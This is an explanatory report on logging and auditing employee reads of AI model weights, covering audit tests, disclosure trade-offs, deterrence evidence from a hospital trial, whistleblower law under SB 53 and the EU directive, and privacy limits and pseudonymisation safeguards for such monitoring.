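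The choice of test reads matters because gaps in logging are seldom random. Suppose a developer keeps weights in 40 buckets and someone forgot to turn on read logging in one of them. If the auditor makes 30 test reads, each in a randomly chosen bucket, the auditor has a 47% chance of missing the gap (0.975^30). One read in each of the 40 buckets would certainly reveal it. The auditor should test every location, and every way of copying data out of it, at least once.

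The list of locations should draw on more than the logging team, which may not know about a forgotten bucket. The cloud provider's bill is a good alternative source because the provider charges for all storage, logged or not.

| Evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Storage bills and lists of clusters | Does the log cover every place that holds weights? |
| Test reads of dummy checkpoints | Does each read appear, how soon, and under whose name? |
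| A random sample of recorded reads | Can the developer match each one to a job and an approval? |
| The history of logging settings | When was logging off, and who changed it? |
| A record from near the end of the retention period | Can anyone still find and read it? |
| Closed alerts, with reviewers' notes | Did a person investigate, and what did they check? |
| Permission lists for weights and logs | Can anyone both read the weights and delete the records? |

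A failure at Anthropic shows why the history of settings matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled filters for about 50,000 outside workers from May 2025 to April 2026, along with the logging that would have recorded what the filters caught. These weren't records of weight reads, but one setting could also turn off a read log without anyone noticing. A daily test read would reveal such a fault by the next morning, whereas an annual audit might not find it for almost a year.

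The auditor doesn't need to see real weights for any of this. For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest a controlled room with no outside network connection, no way to export data, and a log of everything the auditor does there. An auditor of read logs could work in such a room with only the records and dummy files. If the developer still refuses access to the records, the auditor should say so and give only limited assurance, the profession's term for a weaker conclusion based on less evidence.

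### Whether publishing details helps thieves

Developers have a reasonable argument for secrecy. Delaney and colleagues warn that a description of defences against insiders could guide a malicious insider, and recommend putting it in a confidential annex for regulators. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withholds the specific weaknesses in its monitoring partly to keep them out of search engines and AI training data.

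The argument is strongest for faults the company hasn't fixed yet. It is weaker for the existence and general scope of a log, because a log can only deter staff who know about it. Redacting a public document also does little to keep information from insiders who can read the original. Anthropic, for example, shares its unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers describe their security publicly at a high level and give details to a designated agency on request. This would protect sensitive information, but a high-level description is hard to prove wrong. "We monitor access to model weights" could be true of a company that logs one bucket out of 40. Publishing results instead of methods would give outsiders more to judge:

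| Subject | Could be public | For auditors and regulators only |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of weight storage with read logging | Which systems lack it |
| Attribution | Share of reads traced to a named person | Which accounts cause the rest |
| Access | Approximate number of people who can read weights | Their names and roles |
| Detection | Number of authorised tests, and how many reviewers caught | Alert rules and thresholds |
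| Outside checks | Who did the audit, when, and what it covered | Unfixed findings |

If a developer reported that reviewers caught 18 of 20 test copies, a thief would learn little, but a board, customer or regulator could ask about the other two. A very low catch rate could encourage theft, so a developer with that result could give it to a regulator first and publish it after fixing the problem, with a deadline to prevent indefinite delay.

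## How does access logging affect the people it records?

A log of weight reads mostly records honest people doing their jobs. Developers accept this partly because they hope the log will deter thieves, and RAND advises telling employees about the monitoring for that reason. RAND doesn't cite a study showing that this deters theft, and nobody appears to have published one about model weights. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, which routinely log who opens a patient's electronic record.

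### A hospital trial of warning emails

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, its monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they weren't treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night and did not email the other 225. The email said that the system had identified them, that they had no known work-related reason to open the record, and that unauthorised access violated the patient's privacy. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial ended.

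| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Repeats involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The share of repeat offenders was 95% lower among those who got the email, but the study has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues describe the recipients as randomly selected, yet call the trial "nonrandomized" in the title. The registry entry on MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* lists the trial as randomized and its lead sponsor as Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. Culbertson is the company's chief executive and co-founder, according to Protenus' *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees' Unauthorized Access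 to PHI* (2022). The methods section also includes a sentence about Medicaid costs, which the trial didn't study. An independent team should repeat the trial, though the gap between repeat-offense rates of 2% and 40% is far too wide to be due to chance.

The centre logged both groups, so the trial measured only the effect of a personal warning. American hospital staff usually know that their access is logged. If these staff knew, 444 of them still opened a record they shouldn't have, and 90 did it again. The log may have deterred others, but the trial can't show how many. The results suggest that a log has much less effect on people who have already broken the rules if nobody responds.

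The result probably doesn't apply to a deliberate thief. Almost all the repeat violations involved the same patient as the first one, which suggests curiosity about a particular person, perhaps a relative or colleague. Someone stealing a model may need only one complete read, so an email that night would come too late. A thief also has more to gain and has probably considered the risk. Linwei Ding uploaded files for almost a year even though his employer logged transfers to outside storage.

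Warnings should work better on careless or curious employees. In an experiment with about 11,000 employees of a large American company, people who fell for a fake phishing email were less likely to fall for a second one if they got immediate feedback. A developer could send an automatic message after any read that has no matching job or approval. A researcher who had loaded the wrong checkpoint could explain the mistake in a minute, and reviewers would probably have fewer harmless cases to check later. But the message would also alert a thief, so the most serious cases should go straight to an investigator.

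### Time, suspicion and trust

Explaining reads takes little time if software first looks for the job and approval behind each one, but the effect on trust could be more serious. If the 240 false alerts in the earlier two-year example were spread randomly across 300 employees, about 55% of them would receive at least one (1 − (299/300)^240), so a company that treated every alert as an accusation would wrongly accuse more than half of them within two years.

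Safety researchers often test models from several teams, including the most dangerous versions, so they would probably set off more alerts than colleagues who work on one product.

A log also can't show what a person intended. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. They were the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which cites TechCrunch. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she had finished. She says she accidentally opened a confidential email in a phone app and told the executive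 soon afterwards. A log could confirm that her account opened the email, but not whether she meant to. OpenAI's statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, says it found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described, but gives no details.

Some employees also face more suspicion because of their nationality. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast that he was 90% sure Chinese spies already worked at both companies. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he wants mandatory background checks and potentially restrictive hiring rules like those in the aerospace industry. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni" în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports that Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.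 It also cites an estimate by the think tank MacroPolo that 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States come from China and 37% are American. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are responding to concerns about espionage.

Nationality is a weak signal of theft even under assumptions that favour using it. Suppose 38% of the people who can read a developer's weights come from China, and every thief is one of them. Learning that a person comes from China would then raise the estimated probability of theft by a factor of 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38). The alert software in the earlier example raised it by a factor of about 900 without using nationality.

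Extra scrutiny can also seem to confirm the suspicion behind it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, 380 of them from China, and each makes one read a year that nobody can explain. If reviewers check 30% of the reads by Chinese staff and 10% of everyone else's, they will find 114 unexplained reads in the first group and 62 in the second. Chinese employees would account for 65% of the cases despite behaving like their colleagues. American law bars employers from discriminating by national origin. To check for this problem, a developer can have its personnel department compare false-alarm rates between groups, without showing anyone's nationality to the reviewers.

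Losing employees' trust can make thefts harder to detect. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltration. Employees who see the security team as an opponent may stop reporting such concerns. The three researchers wrote in an open letter that the way OpenAI communicated their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. The researchers have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect.

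### How a log can identify a whistleblower

An employee might read a checkpoint to confirm that a model is dangerous and then report the danger to a regulator. The company could use the log to work out who made the report, just as an investigator would use it to find a thief. Suppose the regulator asks about a test result for an unreleased model. If 40 people read the checkpoint that month, 15 opened the document with the result, and three did both, the company can narrow its search to three people within minutes.

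OpenAI has reportedly used internal records to find leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, its security team gives news articles to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. The report comes from The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. It isn't clear whether the method has caught anyone.

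In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that the company had advertised earlier that year for an "insider risk investigator" whose work would include analysing unusual activity. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI used the leak as a pretext because he had taken security concerns to the board, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

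The accounts of the October 2026 firings conflict too. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI denies that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns. No public account appears to connect any of these cases to a log of weight reads.

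A detailed log also makes it easier to find a pretext for punishing someone. Suppose people forget to file a ticket for 2% of their reads. A researcher who makes eight reads a month would then have a 99% chance of at least one read without a ticket over 30 months (1 − 0.98^240), so a company that wanted to punish a critic could almost always find a violation. Before disciplining somebody for a minor lapse, a company should check how it treated other people with the same lapse. Clear rules would also help, and the fired researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what the company allows.

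### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report certain dangers, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

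SB 53's whistleblower protections might not cover an engineer who runs the storage system, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report legal violations to the authorities. SB 53 doesn't include journalists or outside safety organisations among the permitted recipients of reports, so it probably wouldn't protect an employee who sent confidential information directly to such an organisation, even about a serious danger.

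The law restricts retaliation but does not prevent a company from searching its logs. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, but the security team may still be able to identify someone who uses it from a company laptop. The developer should run the channel outside its monitored systems and deny the security team access to the channel's records.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and they may report inside the company or to an authority. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the public faces imminent danger. Anyone handling a report must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential. A company that punishes someone who has made a protected report must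 prove that it had another justified reason.

Under the directive, people who make protected reports also aren't liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. So a log entry showing that someone opened a file outside their project doesn't automatically remove their protection. But the directive covers breaches of law, so an employee who reports a danger that isn't illegal may not be protected.

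### Privacy limits on monitoring employees

The main privacy laws are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which has fully covered employees' data since January 2023.

| Limit | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The employer must specify a purpose and not reuse the records for an incompatible one | Use must fit the purposes the employer disclosed, or compatible ones |
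| Proportionality | Only data the purpose requires, with a written assessment if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights | Collection and use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate |
| Notice | Employees must learn the purpose, the legal basis, who receives the data and how long the employer keeps it | Employees must learn which categories the employer collects, and why, by the time it collects them |
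| Retention | No longer than the purpose requires | No longer than reasonably necessary, with the period or the way of setting it stated in the notice |

Neither law forbids a log of weight reads. A record of who read which weight file, when, and how many bytes they received should be fairly easy to justify, because the files are very valuable and the record contains no private conversations. Searching everyone's messages for the source of a news story would be much harder to justify. Under the GDPR, an employer usually can't rely on employees' consent, because they may be afraid to refuse, so it has to show that its legitimate interest outweighs the employees' interests. National rules can add conditions. In Germany, for example, the employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff.

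Two European Court of Human Rights cases suggest where the limits on workplace monitoring are. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's private messages and fired him. The Court ruled against Romania because Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him about the monitoring in advance, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the Court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket that had good reason to suspect serious theft. These rulings suggest that a developer should tell everyone about the general log and reserve secret monitoring for cases where it has specific grounds for suspicion.

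France's data protection authority recommends keeping access logs for six months to a year in ordinary cases. A developer that keeps raw records of weight reads for 30 months should justify the longer period in writing, and could cite the delay in the Ding case. It should also delete fields that investigators would not need.

Both laws let employees ask for a copy of their data. A developer could go further and show employees their own recorded reads every month. If an employee noticed a read she hadn't made, that might reveal a stolen credential or a read logged under the wrong name.

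### Safeguards and their cost in detection

A developer can hide names from reviewers until the reviewers confirm that an alert needs investigation. A reviewer would see that "person 417" read checkpoint X without a matching job. Hashing the names isn't enough, because a reviewer could hash every name in the staff directory and compare the results. The software should combine each name with a secret key that another team holds. Each person's code should stay the same for as long as the developer keeps the records, because if the key changed every month, reviewers couldn't link the reads in a theft that lasted half a year.

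Replacing names with codes in access logs barely weakens automated detection, since software can still compare a person with their colleagues. It hinders human reviewers more. They can't tell that person 417 has just resigned unless the software adds that fact, and they can't ask a manager about the read without learning who made it. In a team of four, the project alone may reveal the person's name despite the code.

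Requiring two people to approve a request to unmask a name makes it harder for one reviewer to pursue a grudge. One approver could come from the security team and the other from the legal department or a staff committee. Waiting for both may delay an investigation, but it need not delay an automatic block, because software can cut off a suspicious transfer without showing anyone the name. For emergencies at night, one person could unmask a name if the system immediately notified the second, who would review the decision the next morning. Involving a second person also means that more people know about the investigation and could warn the suspect.

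The developer should also log the reviewers' own searches and store those records where reviewers can't change them. Each search for a named person should include a case number, and somebody outside the security team should check every search that lacks one. These rules would hinder detection little if analysts can still search coded records freely, since they often have to explore the data before they know what they are looking for. The search log would also expose a reviewer who looked up everyone who had read a checkpoint mentioned in a news story.

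A written policy can limit use of the log to suspected theft or misuse of weights, faults in the logging system, and audits. It should forbid using the log to judge employees' performance, find journalists' sources or identify anyone who made a safety report. The company would then give up a useful tool against people who leak confidential documents. A thief might claim to be a whistleblower, so an outside lawyer could decide whether a disputed case falls within the policy. Copying a whole model should remain grounds for an investigation even if the person has reported a danger, because a regulator can usually assess the report without the employee taking the weights. The policy should tell employees that a court can order the company to hand over records for purposes the policy doesn't allow.
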